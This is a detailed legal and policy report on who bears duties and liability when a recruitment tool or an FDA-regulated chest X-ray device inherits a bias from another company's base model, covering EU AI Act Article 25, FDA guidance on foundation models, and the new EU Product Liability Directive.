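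Schnurr proposes that a supplier should have duties under Article 25(4) only if it has a direct contract with the provider concerning the high-risk system. He also thinks suppliers should be able to rule out high-risk use, as under Article 25(2), unless their conduct shows that they knew about and accepted it. These limits would protect a developer from thousands of strangers' requests, but Article 25(4) would then rarely apply to open-source general-purpose models, since people who download weights rarely sign such a contract. Lawmakers expressly kept these models within Article 25(4), so it is hard to believe they meant it to have almost no effect on them.

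A better solution might be a standard agreement that the developer publishes alongside the weights and the firm accepts when downloading the model. It could list the known flaws, the tests that revealed them and a contact for questions. Schnurr recommends public disclosure for general information, because it saves developers from answering the same question many times. The AI Office could write the template. Until then, the firm would be safer choosing a base model whose developer or host offers a contract.

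### Can authorities fine a company for not helping?

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's compilation of the amended Act, shows that the final text of the Omnibus added breaches of Articles 25(2) and 25(4) to the offences that carry fines. The maximum is the same as for breaches of the model rules, but for small and medium-sized companies it is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is lower. A developer with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, and a recruitment firm with a turnover of €2 million up to €60,000.

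If there is no agreement, the firm may be in breach as well as its supplier, because Article 25(4) requires both parties to make one. Authorities would probably find it easier to act against the firm than against a developer on another continent, although they must consider each company's degree of responsibility when they set a fine.

The new offence may not cover some suppliers. It applies to "providers and operators", and the Act's definition of an operator does not mention companies that supply only components. A company that sold the firm a dataset of CVs might therefore be neither, even though Article 25(4) requires it to make an agreement. The developer of a general-purpose model is a provider by definition, so the offence should cover it.

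Supervision is divided too. With some exceptions, the AI Office supervises a system built on a general-purpose model if the same company or corporate group made both. The recruitment firm and its base model's developer are separate companies, so a national authority would supervise the hiring tool while the Commission supervised the model. If the national authority found a bias in the tool, it would have to work with the Commission to trace that bias into the base model.

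### When information passes through several suppliers

The firm might rent its model from a cloud host that got it from the developer. Schnurr compares two ways for information to reach the firm. The firm could make a separate agreement with every supplier, or each supplier could collect information from the one before it and pass it on.

The wording of Article 25(4) fits separate agreements better, because it mentions only the high-risk provider and its suppliers. Schnurr argues that separate agreements quickly become unworkable. A system for analysing job applications might combine several AI agents, each with its own model, and call outside services such as search engines while it runs. The provider might not know all of its suppliers, and a search engine's operator would not know that it was helping to assess applicants.

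He therefore recommends passing information along the chain of existing contracts. This is more practical, but Article 25(4) does not oblige the developer to inform the cloud host, so the firm would depend on a contract it had not signed. Warnings can also get lost at each handover, as they can with model cards.

Schnurr distinguishes between information that a provider requests and information that a supplier sends unprompted. Known flaws should fall under the second, since the provider cannot ask about a problem it has never heard of. He also suggests that suppliers could give highly sensitive information, such as details of security weaknesses, to a regulator or trusted third party instead. That might show that the supplier had been careful, but the provider could not repair a weakness it had not been told about. Schnurr acknowledges that Article 25(4) currently provides no separate legal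 basis for either channel.

A supplier's improvement can also cause a fault further down the chain. CERRE describes a hospital where one system scores patients' risk before surgery and another uses that score to decide when to raise an alarm afterwards. The first system's provider retrains it on newer data, making it more accurate for elderly patients. The alarm system may now work less well because its developer tested it with the old scores. The update might count as routine under the Act, and nobody has changed the alarm system itself, so the alarm system's provider needs the hospital or the other supplier to warn it.

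### The delay to 2027 and 2028

The high-risk rules were due to apply to hiring tools from 2 August 2026. The Omnibus moved the date to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, which include hiring tools, and set 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I. According to the Council of the European Union's document, the Omnibus delayed the rules because technical standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready, which would have made compliance much more expensive.

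The Commission had proposed linking the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards and guidance. KIBV objected to letting the Commission decide the timing and asked for fixed dates, which lawmakers later adopted. It also wanted the dates to move automatically if the standards were late, but they will not, so companies may not have the standards in time to meet the deadline.

The delay leaves job applicants without these protections for another sixteen months. It also postpones the firm's right to information under Article 25, which starts to apply to hiring tools on the same day as the duties it is supposed to help with. The firm has to understand its base model long before that day, so it should ask for the information while it is still choosing a model and can go to another supplier if refused.

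The Commission has promised guidance on how to share these responsibilities. EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* reproduces a list of planned guidelines, including ones on responsibilities along the value chain and on substantial modification. The Commission missed its February 2026 deadline for related guidelines on which systems are high-risk and released a draft on 19 May (Duball, 2026, *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*). In June, CERRE described the value-chain guidelines as forthcoming, and there is no clear evidence that the Commission has published them since. The amended Act requires guidelines on Article 25 but sets no deadline for them.

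### When a repair brings new duties

If the upstream developer corrects its model, the recruitment firm may want to switch to the new version. CERRE treats replacing the underlying model as a possible substantial modification, which would require a new conformity assessment. The need for a new assessment depends largely on whether the firm planned for such changes in the first one. The firm should therefore describe in advance how it will replace the base model, which tests the new version must pass, and how much the scores for each group may change.

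The same question arises for smaller changes, such as when an employer retrains the tool on the past year's applications or lowers the cut-off for the shortlist. Either change could affect some groups more than others. CERRE warns that if the Commission defines substantial modification too broadly, companies may avoid improving their systems. It suggests that regulators could instead check periodically whether many small updates add up to a substantial modification.

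The rules for older products create a stronger reason to leave a flaw alone. If the firm puts its tool on the market before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules will apply only if it significantly changes the design after that date. Until it makes such a change, it can keep selling the same version to new customers. Replacing a biased base model in 2028 could count as a significant change and trigger all the high-risk duties at once.

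As an exception, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private employer could keep using the old version indefinitely without the Act's high-risk rules applying, although anti-discrimination laws would still protect its applicants.

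## What does the FDA expect of a medical device maker that builds on another company's model?

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) holds the company that markets a medical device responsible for the whole device, including any parts it bought. US medical device rules put nearly all duties on the maker, while the EU's high-risk rules divide them between a product's maker and its model supplier.

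The base model's developer normally has no duties to the FDA. The agency's quality rule does not apply to companies that only make components, and a general-purpose model is not a medical device unless somebody intends it for a medical use. But a developer that advertised its model for diagnosing pneumonia would be marketing a medical device. The FDA took the same position on generative AI in August 2026. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the device maker has to evaluate the finished device, and evaluating the foundation model is not a substitute.

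Suppose a company sells software that checks chest X-rays for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) and moves suspicious ones to the top of the radiologist's list. The company licensed an imaging model from a larger developer and fine-tuned it on X-rays from a few hospitals. The licensed model is less accurate for some patients, and neither company has noticed.

### Bias in chest X-ray models

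Researchers have found this kind of flaw in real imaging models. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*, tested one on 127,118 X-rays from 42,884 patients. It performed 10.7% to 11.6% worse than its average across all groups at detecting pleural effusion in Black patients, and 6.8% to 7.8% worse than average at recognising X-rays with no abnormality in women.

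They also compared the features that the model extracts from X-rays, since a device maker would build on those features. They differed significantly in 10 of 12 comparisons between sexes or racial groups, compared with only four for a conventional model trained for the same task. This suggests that some of the bias was in the base model before anyone adapted it, though all the X-rays came from a single dataset.

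Using five datasets from around the world, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Demographic Bias of Expert-Level Vision-Language Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* that the models missed disease in marginalised groups more often than radiologists did. The problem was worse for patients who belonged to two of these groups, such as Black women. The X-ray company therefore has good reason to expect a gap in its own product, but these results don't show how large it is.

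### What the maker tells the FDA about the base model

The FDA's most detailed advice is in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, a draft guidance issued on 7 January 2025. It covers what a maker should include when asking the FDA for permission to sell a device. The X-ray company would probably submit a 510(k), in which it must show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

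The draft is not binding, and even a final version would mostly contain recommendations. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finalising the draft is among the FDA's top priorities for the fiscal year that began in October 2026. A company would still be unwise to ignore the draft, because it is based on the FDA's experience of reviewing such devices.

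The draft says that a maker that used a pretrained model should "specify the dataset that was used for pre-training" and explain how it obtained the model. Its cybersecurity section also warns that attackers could exploit pretrained models with inherent biases and amplify those biases with skewed fine-tuning data.

DLA Piper's *FDA issues Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions draft guidance* (2025) notes that the draft does not directly address third-party or open-source foundation models. The draft has no section on them, but its request about pretrained models applies no matter who trained the model, so the X-ray company can't leave the question blank just because it bought the model. DLA Piper acknowledges this request. Its more important criticism is that the FDA doesn't explain what a maker should do if the information is unavailable, or how much information would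 be enough.

A licensed model makes several of the FDA's other requests hard to meet. The FDA asks for a description of the model detailed enough for "a competent AI practitioner to produce an equivalent model". It also asks for the training data's clinical sites, collection dates, limitations and patient characteristics. The X-ray company can give these details for its own fine-tuning data, but it may know only that the supplier pretrained the model on "a large collection of medical images".

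Under the FDA's draft, a maker that lacks demographic information about the patients in its data should explain why and justify using the data anyway. If this means it can't analyse the results by group, it should also explain how it has controlled the resulting risk. The X-ray company could reasonably take the same approach to the missing pretraining data, explaining that the supplier refused to disclose it and relying on thorough tests of the finished device. The draft doesn't guarantee that the FDA will accept this.

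Secrecy about pretraining data can also undermine those tests. The FDA wants test data to be independent of the training data, and suggests that drawing it from at least three geographically diverse US clinical sites may be appropriate. The X-ray company can keep its own test images away from its engineers, but the supplier may have trained on public X-rays from the same hospitals. The device would then score better on the test than on new patients. The safest solution is to test on X-rays taken after the supplier finished training.

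### Testing the product on each group

The FDA recommends analysing results by factors such as sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease characteristics, clinical site and equipment. Equipment matters because a model can learn to recognise a particular scanner instead of the disease.

Suppose the company tests its product on 500 patients who have pleural effusion, including 60 Black patients.

| Patients with effusion | Number tested | Number detected | Detection rate |
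|---|---|---|---|
| Black patients | 60 | 48 | 80% |
| All other patients | 440 | 412 | 94% |
| Total | 500 | 460 | 92% |

The overall rate looks good, but the device misses one in five Black patients with the condition and only about one in sixteen of the others. With 60 Black patients, the 95% confidence interval for their 80% detection rate runs from about 68% to 88%, so the device is very unlikely to detect 92% of cases in this group. If the company had tested only 15 Black patients and detected 12, the rate would still be 80%, but the interval would run from about 55% to 93%, and the company could have dismissed the gap as chance.

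The FDA's draft might allow the smaller test. A maker needs enough patients for a statistically reliable result in a group only if it makes a specific claim about that group. Otherwise, it should try to include "reasonable numbers" of patients from that group. A company that wants to find an inherited bias should therefore plan a larger test than the minimum the FDA might accept.

A quality check could hide the gap. Many devices reject poor-quality X-rays before analysing them, and some of the rejected images may be difficult cases instead. If the X-ray product rejected 10 of the 12 Black patients' images it now misreads, its apparent detection rate in this group would rise to 96%, although it would still not help those 10 patients. The FDA recommends counting the rejected images and recalculating the results as if the model had got them all wrong.

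The company may also need to test how radiologists perform with the device, using a reader study in which they interpret the same images with and without it. Radiologists may catch some of the errors caused by an inherited flaw, but they may also look less carefully at an X-ray that the software has put at the bottom of the list.

Once the company has found the gap, it has to deal with the risk, and the FDA doesn't need to know whether the base model or the fine-tuning caused it. The company could fine-tune on more X-rays from Black patients, lower the score at which the device raises an alert, or use another base model. It could also narrow the device's intended use, though excluding Black patients would be hard to defend and would deny them the product's benefits.

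According to the draft, telling users about a significant risk, including poor performance in some groups, may not adequately control that risk on its own. A general disclaimer, like those in many model cards, would fall well short of adequate control.

### The FDA's example model card

The draft includes an example model card for users and the public. The maker can put such a card in the public summary of its submission or in the device's labelling. The card covers who should use the device and for what purpose, how accurate it is, and how the maker developed it and manages its risks and updates.

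The model card has entries for "known biases or failure modes" and for groups of patients that the data represents poorly. The EU's minimum documentation list for general-purpose models has neither. A hospital that read a well-completed card would know that the X-ray product detects fewer cases in Black patients and could then decide whether to buy it.

The card is less useful for tracing the cause because it has no separate entry for the base model's name, version or developer. It mentions identifying pretrained models only as one example of how a maker might ensure that the device meets its requirements. If researchers found a flaw in the licensed model, hospitals might not be able to tell from the card whether their product contained that model. The FDA could fix this by adding one line to the card.

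Makers don't have to use a model card. They may also leave trade secrets out of the public summary, and the supplier's name could count as a trade secret if the licence is confidential.

### Controls on the supplier

The FDA's guidance on off-the-shelf software, which predates foundation models, covers generally available components whose development the device maker does not fully control. The maker should identify the component and its version, explain why it is suitable, and assess what would happen if it failed. For the riskiest uses, the FDA also wants assurance that the supplier's development methods were adequate, preferably from an audit.

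This approach fits a licensed imaging model fairly well, but it was designed for components such as operating systems, which can crash or have security weaknesses. An imaging model can also be less accurate for Black patients. An audit of the supplier's coding practices would not reveal that problem unless the auditor also examined the training data and the model's results for each patient group.

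The FDA also has a quality rule that governs how companies design and make devices. The current version took effect on 2 February 2026 and incorporates the international standard ISO 13485, which requires a maker to choose and monitor its suppliers according to the risk involved and to check that what it buys meets its requirements. Where applicable, the supplier must agree in writing to notify the maker before making changes that could affect whether its product meets those requirements.

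The X-ray company should therefore negotiate the contract before it starts fine-tuning. At a minimum, it needs a fixed version of the model, advance notice of changes, reports of newly discovered flaws, and any results broken down by patient group. The quality rule binds only the device maker, so the company can't use it to force a supplier to agree. A company that downloads an open-weight model may have no contract to negotiate.

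DLA Piper notes that the January 2025 draft contains no detailed advice on supplier controls or quality agreements for AI. The FDA also generally does not check compliance with the quality rule when it reviews a 510(k), so it could clear the X-ray product without examining the supplier contract. An inspector might then discover a missing clause only after hospitals had started using the product.

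### Monitoring after the sale

Device makers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA. These reports can fail to reveal a biased detection rate, because a missed effusion looks like an individual error until somebody compares many patients.

The January 2025 draft describes a monitoring plan that a maker could use to look for such patterns. The plan would track the device's accuracy, changes in the patients and equipment, and faults in the incoming data, and set out how the maker will correct problems and inform users. The FDA generally does not require such a plan for a 510(k), but it can require one for a new type of device or as a condition of approving a high-risk one.

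Monitoring a small group takes time. If the hospitals using the X-ray product confirmed five cases of effusion in Black patients each month, the company would need a year to collect as many as it had in its original test. The company also depends on hospitals to report the final diagnosis, since it can't tell from the device's output which cases the device missed.

### When the supplier updates the model

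If the supplier releases a version that detects more disease overall, the effect on the X-ray product depends on how the device maker gets the model.

| How the company gets the model | What the update changes at first | What the company has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Its own copy of the weights | Nothing | Decide whether to adopt the new version, then fine-tune and test again |
| Rented, with a fixed version | Nothing, until the supplier retires the old version | Test the replacement before then |
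| Rented, without a fixed version | The device itself, perhaps without notice | Detect the change, retest, and stop using the device if necessary |

If a change could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness, the maker normally needs a new 510(k) before selling the changed version. It can avoid this for some changes with a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA authorises in advance. Under the FDA's final guidance on these plans for AI devices, reissued in August 2025, the maker describes the changes it expects to make, sets out how it will develop, test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks.

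The X-ray company could use such a plan to replace the licensed model with later versions, if each one passes the specified tests. A new version might detect 470 of the 500 effusions in a fresh test with the same mix of patients, but only 45 of the 60 in Black patients. The overall rate would rise from 92% to 94%, while the rate for Black patients would fall from 80% to 75%. A plan that set a minimum only for the overall rate would let the company release this version without asking the FDA, so the plan should also set a minimum for each important group.

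These plans work best when the maker controls the change. The X-ray company can describe how it will retrain on new hospital data but not what its supplier will do next year. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that changes to generative models may be hard to specify in advance. If the supplier changed the model's architecture or the kind of images the model accepts, the new version would probably fall outside the plan.

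Unannounced changes are a greater problem for devices that run on a rented model. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) explains that after release, the quality rule requires new verification when the maker changes the design. A model that changes continuously, or becomes less accurate without any specific change, doesn't fit this rule well because the device maker may not know there is anything to verify.

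One defence is to run a fixed set of tests every night. In *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get such devices authorised, says it proposed this to the FDA in 2024. The tests would quickly detect a sudden change in the model, but only for the kinds of patients in the test set. They would not detect a change in a hospital's patients, so the device maker would still need to monitor real use.

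### A confidential file on the base model

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices. One of its 26 questions is how device makers should detect and evaluate changes to another company's foundation model. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* says that the paper is not guidance and does not change policy. Covington expects that formal guidance could take months or years.

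The most relevant proposal is a voluntary master file for foundation models. The model's developer would send confidential information directly to the FDA, and a device maker could refer to the file in its own submission with the developer's permission. Hall Render says the file might include the origin of the training data, known limitations and failure modes, results for different patient groups, and commitments about updates.

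The FDA already has similar files for drugs. Morrison Foerster's *4 questions about the FDA's approach to generative AI* (2026) reports the lawyer Brigid DeCoursey Bondoc's comparison to a gel capsule manufacturer, which may not want to share its ingredients with the company that fills the capsules, even though the FDA needs to know them when it assesses the drug.

A master file could solve the X-ray company's problem of describing the pretraining data. It might not help the company find the flaw, because the supplier could tell the FDA that the model is less accurate for Black patients without telling the company. The FDA's reviewers could ask for more tests on that group, but the company would still be responsible for a device whose main component it did not fully understand. A drug company's incomplete knowledge of a capsule is less serious, since the capsule doesn't decide who needs treatment.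 The FDA should at least require a supplier that uses a master file to give device makers a summary of known flaws.

Developers may not file anything. According to Innolitics, the FDA acknowledges that they may have "limited incentive to disclose". Innolitics thinks a file could help a developer attract medical customers, which might persuade a company that sells imaging models. Those customers would probably matter less to a developer of general-purpose models, for which medical devices are a small part of the business.

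The paper also raises the possibility of accepting more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for better monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly supports this because early studies are expensive and test only one version of a model. Lenz notes that the FDA has suggested similar trades before but has been reluctant to make them. The trade would be risky for an inherited bias, because the X-ray company can find the gap with 60 suitable patients before the sale, while monitoring would find it only after the device had missed real cases.

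The FDA asked who should do this monitoring, and Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists clinicians, hospitals and professional societies among the candidates. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that groups representing healthcare providers objected to taking on too much and urged the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the devices' safety and performance. They argue that the companies that make the tools are best equipped to evaluate them. This is convincing for testing before sale, but only hospitals can see patients' later diagnoses. RAPS's *GenAI* counted more than 500 comments on the paper, with widely varied advice.

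### An authorised device that uses a language model

The FDA has cleared at least one device that uses a large language model. Innolitics identifies it as UpDoc's product, which received 510(k) clearance on 23 December 2025 for a narrow function under a clinician's supervision. The language model handles the conversation, while a fixed protocol determines what the device does.

This design limits the harm from an inherited flaw. If the base model tends to make up medical advice, the protocol can keep that advice from becoming a treatment decision. The model could still misunderstand a patient, perhaps more often for people with some accents or dialects, and pass the wrong information to the protocol. The X-ray product has less of this protection because the licensed model interprets the image itself.

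### Clinical tools that the FDA does not review

These expectations apply only if the software is a medical device. Hall Render lists care coordination, clinical documentation, patient outreach and workflow support among the uses that may fall outside the FDA's authority. Note-taking software like Nabla's could therefore reach clinics without any FDA review of its speech model if the software only documents the visit.

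Congress also excluded some software that helps health professionals make decisions. To be excluded, the software must not analyse medical images or signals, so the X-ray product does not qualify. It must support the professional's judgement by drawing on medical information such as patient records or treatment guidelines. The professional must also be able to independently review the basis for each recommendation.

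The FDA updated its guidance on this exclusion in January 2026. Arnold & Porter explain that the agency considers whether the software supports or replaces a professional's judgement. The update relaxed the FDA's approach to tools that offer a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate. A tool that suggests treatments to patients does not qualify for the exclusion, because patients are not health professionals.

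Two products built on the same language model can therefore get very different scrutiny. If the model recommends weaker pain relief for some groups, the FDA might review a product that gives this advice directly to patients, but not one that gives it to doctors with reasons and references. The exclusion assumes that doctors will notice bad advice. They may well notice a wrong dose, but because they see one patient at a time, they are unlikely to notice that the tool treats groups differently.

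Hospitals also build tools for their own use. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, has argued that Congress should create separate rules for AI models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves. He thinks the government should neither treat these models as commercial devices nor leave them unregulated, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. A hospital that fine-tunes a base model is both the downstream developer and the deployer, so it can compare the model's output with its own patients' later diagnoses. But it would know no more about the pretraining data than the X-ray company does.

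## Who is liable when an inherited flaw causes harm?

Regulators can fine a company or make it withdraw a product, but the people it harmed usually have to claim compensation themselves. Product liability law covers a patient who was physically injured because the X-ray software missed an effusion. It generally does not cover an applicant who lost a chance of a job because the recruitment firm's tool marked them down for listing Tamil. In both cases, the company that pays may try to recover the money from the base model's developer, and its chances depend largely on their contract.

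### What the contracts say

Open-weight licences leave almost all of the cost with the user. Under the Apache 2.0 licence, developers supply the files "as is" and are not liable for damages unless the law or a written agreement requires otherwise. A company may give its own customers a warranty on an Apache-licensed model, but it must then cover any claims made against the original developers because of that warranty. The MIT licence also disclaims warranties and liability.

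Meta's licence for Llama 3.3 goes further by requiring the user to indemnify Meta, which means covering Meta's costs if a third party makes a claim over the user's product. If the recruitment firm had built its tool on Llama 3.3 and a rejected applicant sued Meta, Meta could claim its costs from the firm.

Business terms for rented models commonly cap the provider's liability at about what the customer paid over the previous year. If the firm pays €30,000 a year for its model and a flaw costs it €400,000 in settlements and lost customers, it could recover at most €30,000 under such a cap. Providers often promise to defend customers against copyright claims, but that promise doesn't cover biased scores and may not cover a model that the customer has fine-tuned.

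Companies that sell AI products pass on risk in the same way. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves clients to bear the losses its AI agent causes.

These terms bind only the companies that agreed to them. The applicant and the patient have no contract with the base model's developer, so its disclaimers do not by themselves prevent them from suing it.

### The rejected applicant

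The applicant's most promising claim is usually against the employer, under anti-discrimination law. In the EU, if an applicant presents facts that suggest discrimination, the employer then has to prove that it treated applicants equally. The applicant does not have to prove whether the bias came from the base model, the fine-tuning or the employer's own cut-off score. Getting facts that suggest discrimination is hard, because a rejected applicant sees only one decision and may not know that software made it.

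American applicants may also be able to sue the tool's supplier. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California ruled in July 2024 that a claim could proceed against a supplier of screening software as the employers' agent. The judge did not decide whether the software was biased. The same argument would be much harder to use against the base model's developer, which never handled any applications.

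The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 that would have made it easier to prove fault in cases like the applicant's. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 as part of its drive to simplify EU law, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. When the European Parliament debated the subject on 22 October 2026, Socialist and Green members called for new liability rules, while the centre-right's Arba Kokalari said that the AI Act already gave the EU a full rulebook. But the AI Act's rules for models and hiring tools do not give a rejected applicant a right to compensation. One supporter of new rules, the Italian member Brando Benifei, discusses the difficulty of assigning responsibility along the supply chain in an interview with Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*

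### Software as a product in the EU

The patient has a clearer legal claim. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. It makes manufacturers liable for defective products even if they were careful, and it defines software as a product, whether customers install it or use it over the internet.

Only individuals can claim, and only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and loss of data that they do not use professionally. Damage to property used only for work does not count. Discrimination, invasion of privacy and purely financial loss are not grounds for a claim by themselves, so the rejected applicant has to rely on other laws.

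The new rules cover products that reach the EU market from 9 December 2026. The Directive's original wording was "after 9 December", but a correction made the start date a day earlier. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, although Product Law Perspective (2026) notes that a later substantial modification or update can bring them under the new rules.

Each member state has to write the Directive into its own law, and many will be late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from late summer, found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Another twelve countries had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and five had made no known progress. Germany published its new act on 27 October. Austria's government had not put a bill to parliament by 4 December, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026).

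If a country misses the deadline, an injured person generally cannot sue a company under the Directive itself. The country's courts must interpret existing national law in line with the Directive as far as they can, and the person may have a claim against the state for the delay.

Suppose the X-ray company releases its software in Germany in 2027. The software misses fluid around a Black patient's lungs and leaves the X-ray near the bottom of the radiologist's list. The radiologist reads it two days later, and by then the patient needs emergency surgery.

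A product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect or than the law requires. Courts must consider foreseeable uses and the needs of the people the product is for. Software that misses effusions far more often in Black patients than in others could well be defective, since hospitals treat both.

A warning would not necessarily protect the company from liability. The Directive's preamble says that a manufacturer cannot avoid liability "simply by listing all conceivable side effects". A sentence about possible bias in a model card is therefore a weak defence, although a precise warning might affect which uses a court regards as foreseeable.

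One successful claim could make later ones easier, because a court may find a product defective if it belongs to the same production series as one already proved defective. Copies of a released model version fit this description well because they are identical, but a court might refuse to treat products that different companies have fine-tuned from that version as a series, since they differ from one another.

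### Which companies the patient can sue

The X-ray company is liable for the whole product, including the components it chose to build in. The maker of a defective component is also liable if that component made the product defective. The patient can claim the full amount from either company but cannot collect it twice. A company that sells somebody else's product under its own name also counts as a manufacturer.

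The Directive does not expressly mention base models, so the courts will have to decide whether they count as components. It defines a component as any item, "tangible or intangible", built into or connected with a product, which seems broad enough to include a base model. The developer could argue that a file of weights is only a list of numbers, and that the Directive excludes information and "mere source code". This argument looks weak, because a computer runs the weights to produce the score that delayed the patient's treatment.

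If the developer is outside the EU, the patient can also claim from the importer or from the developer's authorised representative in the EU. The AI Act requires some model providers to appoint a representative, who might qualify, but many open-source developers are exempt, so the patient might have nobody in the EU to sue over the base model.

The developer can try to prove that the defect probably did not exist when it supplied the model. It can also argue that the defect is attributable to the design of the X-ray product or to the X-ray company's instructions. Either defence would lead to an argument about fine-tuning, in which the developer could say that its model was sound and that the X-ray company introduced the gap by training on images from only a few hospitals.

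Both companies can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time. This defence depends on the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, not on what either company knew. Researchers have published tests of X-ray models by race and sex for years, so the defence is weak for the accuracy gap. It could work for a well-hidden backdoor, because no known method reliably detects every backdoor. Whether the defence is available will also vary by country. Reed Smith expects Finland to keep excluding it, while Germany allows it for most products.

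### Who is liable after a modification?

Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it becomes the manufacturer of the modified product. Product safety law defines which changes are substantial. If that law has no test, a change is substantial if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way not foreseen in the original risk assessment, and changes or increases the danger.

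A hospital group that retrained the X-ray software on its own images and supplied it to other hospitals could become a manufacturer in this way. It would escape liability if it could prove that the defect was in a part its modification did not affect. This defence works well for a machine with separate parts, but full fine-tuning may change any of the weights, so the group would struggle to identify an unaffected part. If it had trained an adapter instead, it could show that the original weights were unchanged, but the output would depend on both those weights and the adapter.

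The X-ray company gains little from this defence, because it manufactures the product and is responsible for its components. The AI Act's one-third test does not help the company either, because that test concerns a model provider's duties, not compensation.

An open-weight licence could also make a commercial developer liable for defects that strangers introduce by fine-tuning. A manufacturer cannot blame a later substantial modification that was within its control, and the Directive's definition of control includes changes the manufacturer "authorises or consents to". Read literally, that definition could cover any fine-tuning, because the licence lets everyone modify the model. A court would probably look for consent to a particular change, since the preamble says that merely making it possible to connect other components is not consent.

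A manufacturer that can still update its software remains liable for defects that an update introduces, and for failing to supply updates needed to keep the product safe. The provider of a rented model can update it, but a developer can't update weights that others have downloaded. The X-ray company controls its own copy, so it would find it hard to defend using the old version after learning of the flaw.

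Publishing a correction does not prove that the earlier version was defective. This rule is useful, because developers might otherwise keep quiet about improvements.

### Free and open-source models

The Directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a manufacturer builds such software into a commercial product, the manufacturer, not the software's author, is liable for its defects. If the X-ray company had used a university's free imaging model, the patient could normally claim only from the X-ray company.

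Software does not qualify for the exclusion just because it is free of charge. A company can still supply it commercially, for example in exchange for users' personal data that the company uses for other purposes. Placing software on an open repository does not count as putting it on the market, unless the company does so as part of its business.

Many popular open-weight models come from companies that also sell access to their models or related services. The Directive does not specify whether free weights that attract customers to a paid service are part of a commercial activity. Januschewsky, a small-business owner in Austria who is about to release an app, suspects that the business connection matters more than the price. That seems the better reading, although it gives developers a reason to stop releasing weights.

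| How the X-ray company got the base model | Can the patient claim from the model's developer? | Can the patient claim from the X-ray company? |
|---|---|---|
| Paid licence | Yes, if a defect in the model made the product defective | Yes |
| Free and open-source, from a university with no related business | No | Yes |
| Free and open-source, from a company that sells related services | Unclear | Yes |
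| Free, from a company whose licence restricts who may use the model | Probably, because the licence may not count as open-source | Yes |

If the X-ray company is insolvent and the developer is excluded, the patient may get nothing. Member states may set up compensation schemes for such cases but do not have to.

### What the patient has to prove

The patient must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused an injury. The Directive makes this easier. If the patient presents a plausible case, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, and the defendant may have to compile it into new documents. The court can protect trade secrets, for example by restricting who sees them. If the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective.

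This duty covers evidence the defendant has. The X-ray company can hand over its test results and fine-tuning data, but not another company's pretraining records. The Directive leaves disclosure by third parties to national law. A patient who wants the developer's records should therefore consider suing both companies from the start.

A court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm. Failing to keep legally required logs can be enough. For AI in medical devices, the AI Act's high-risk rules apply only from August 2028, so a patient injured in 2027 would have to rely on a breach of other rules, such as those for medical devices.

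Even with the evidence, a single injury can be hard to attribute to a bias. In the X-ray company's test, the software missed 12 of 60 effusions in Black patients (20%) and 28 of 440 in other patients (6.4%). At the lower rate, it would have missed about 4 of the 60. The gap between the two rates therefore accounts for about 8 of the 12 misses (68%), and the other 4 would probably have happened anyway. This assumes that the X-rays in the two groups were equally difficult to read.

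Nobody can tell which of the 12 patients are among the 8, but each can claim a 68% chance that the gap caused the miss. That would satisfy a court that requires causation to be more likely than not, but some European courts normally require a much higher probability. If the software had detected 88% of effusions in Black patients, the probability would be only 47%, and every patient might lose even though the bias had harmed some of them.

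The Directive deals with part of this problem. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient has to show only that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely, and does not have to explain how the AI works. Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that could make it easier for patients to qualify for this lower burden of proof. The manufacturer can still rebut the patient's case with evidence such as a radiologist's opinion that the effusion was too faint for any software to find.

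A patient who brings a claim against the X-ray company does not have to show whether the base model or the fine-tuning caused the harm, because the company is liable for both. But that question has to be answered when someone seeks money from the base model's developer.

| Claim | Does the claimant have to separate the base model from the fine-tuning? |
|---|---|
| Applicant against the employer, for discrimination | No |
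| Patient against the X-ray company | No |
| Patient against the base model's developer | Yes, though the court may presume some of the facts |
| X-ray company against the developer, to recover what it paid | Usually |

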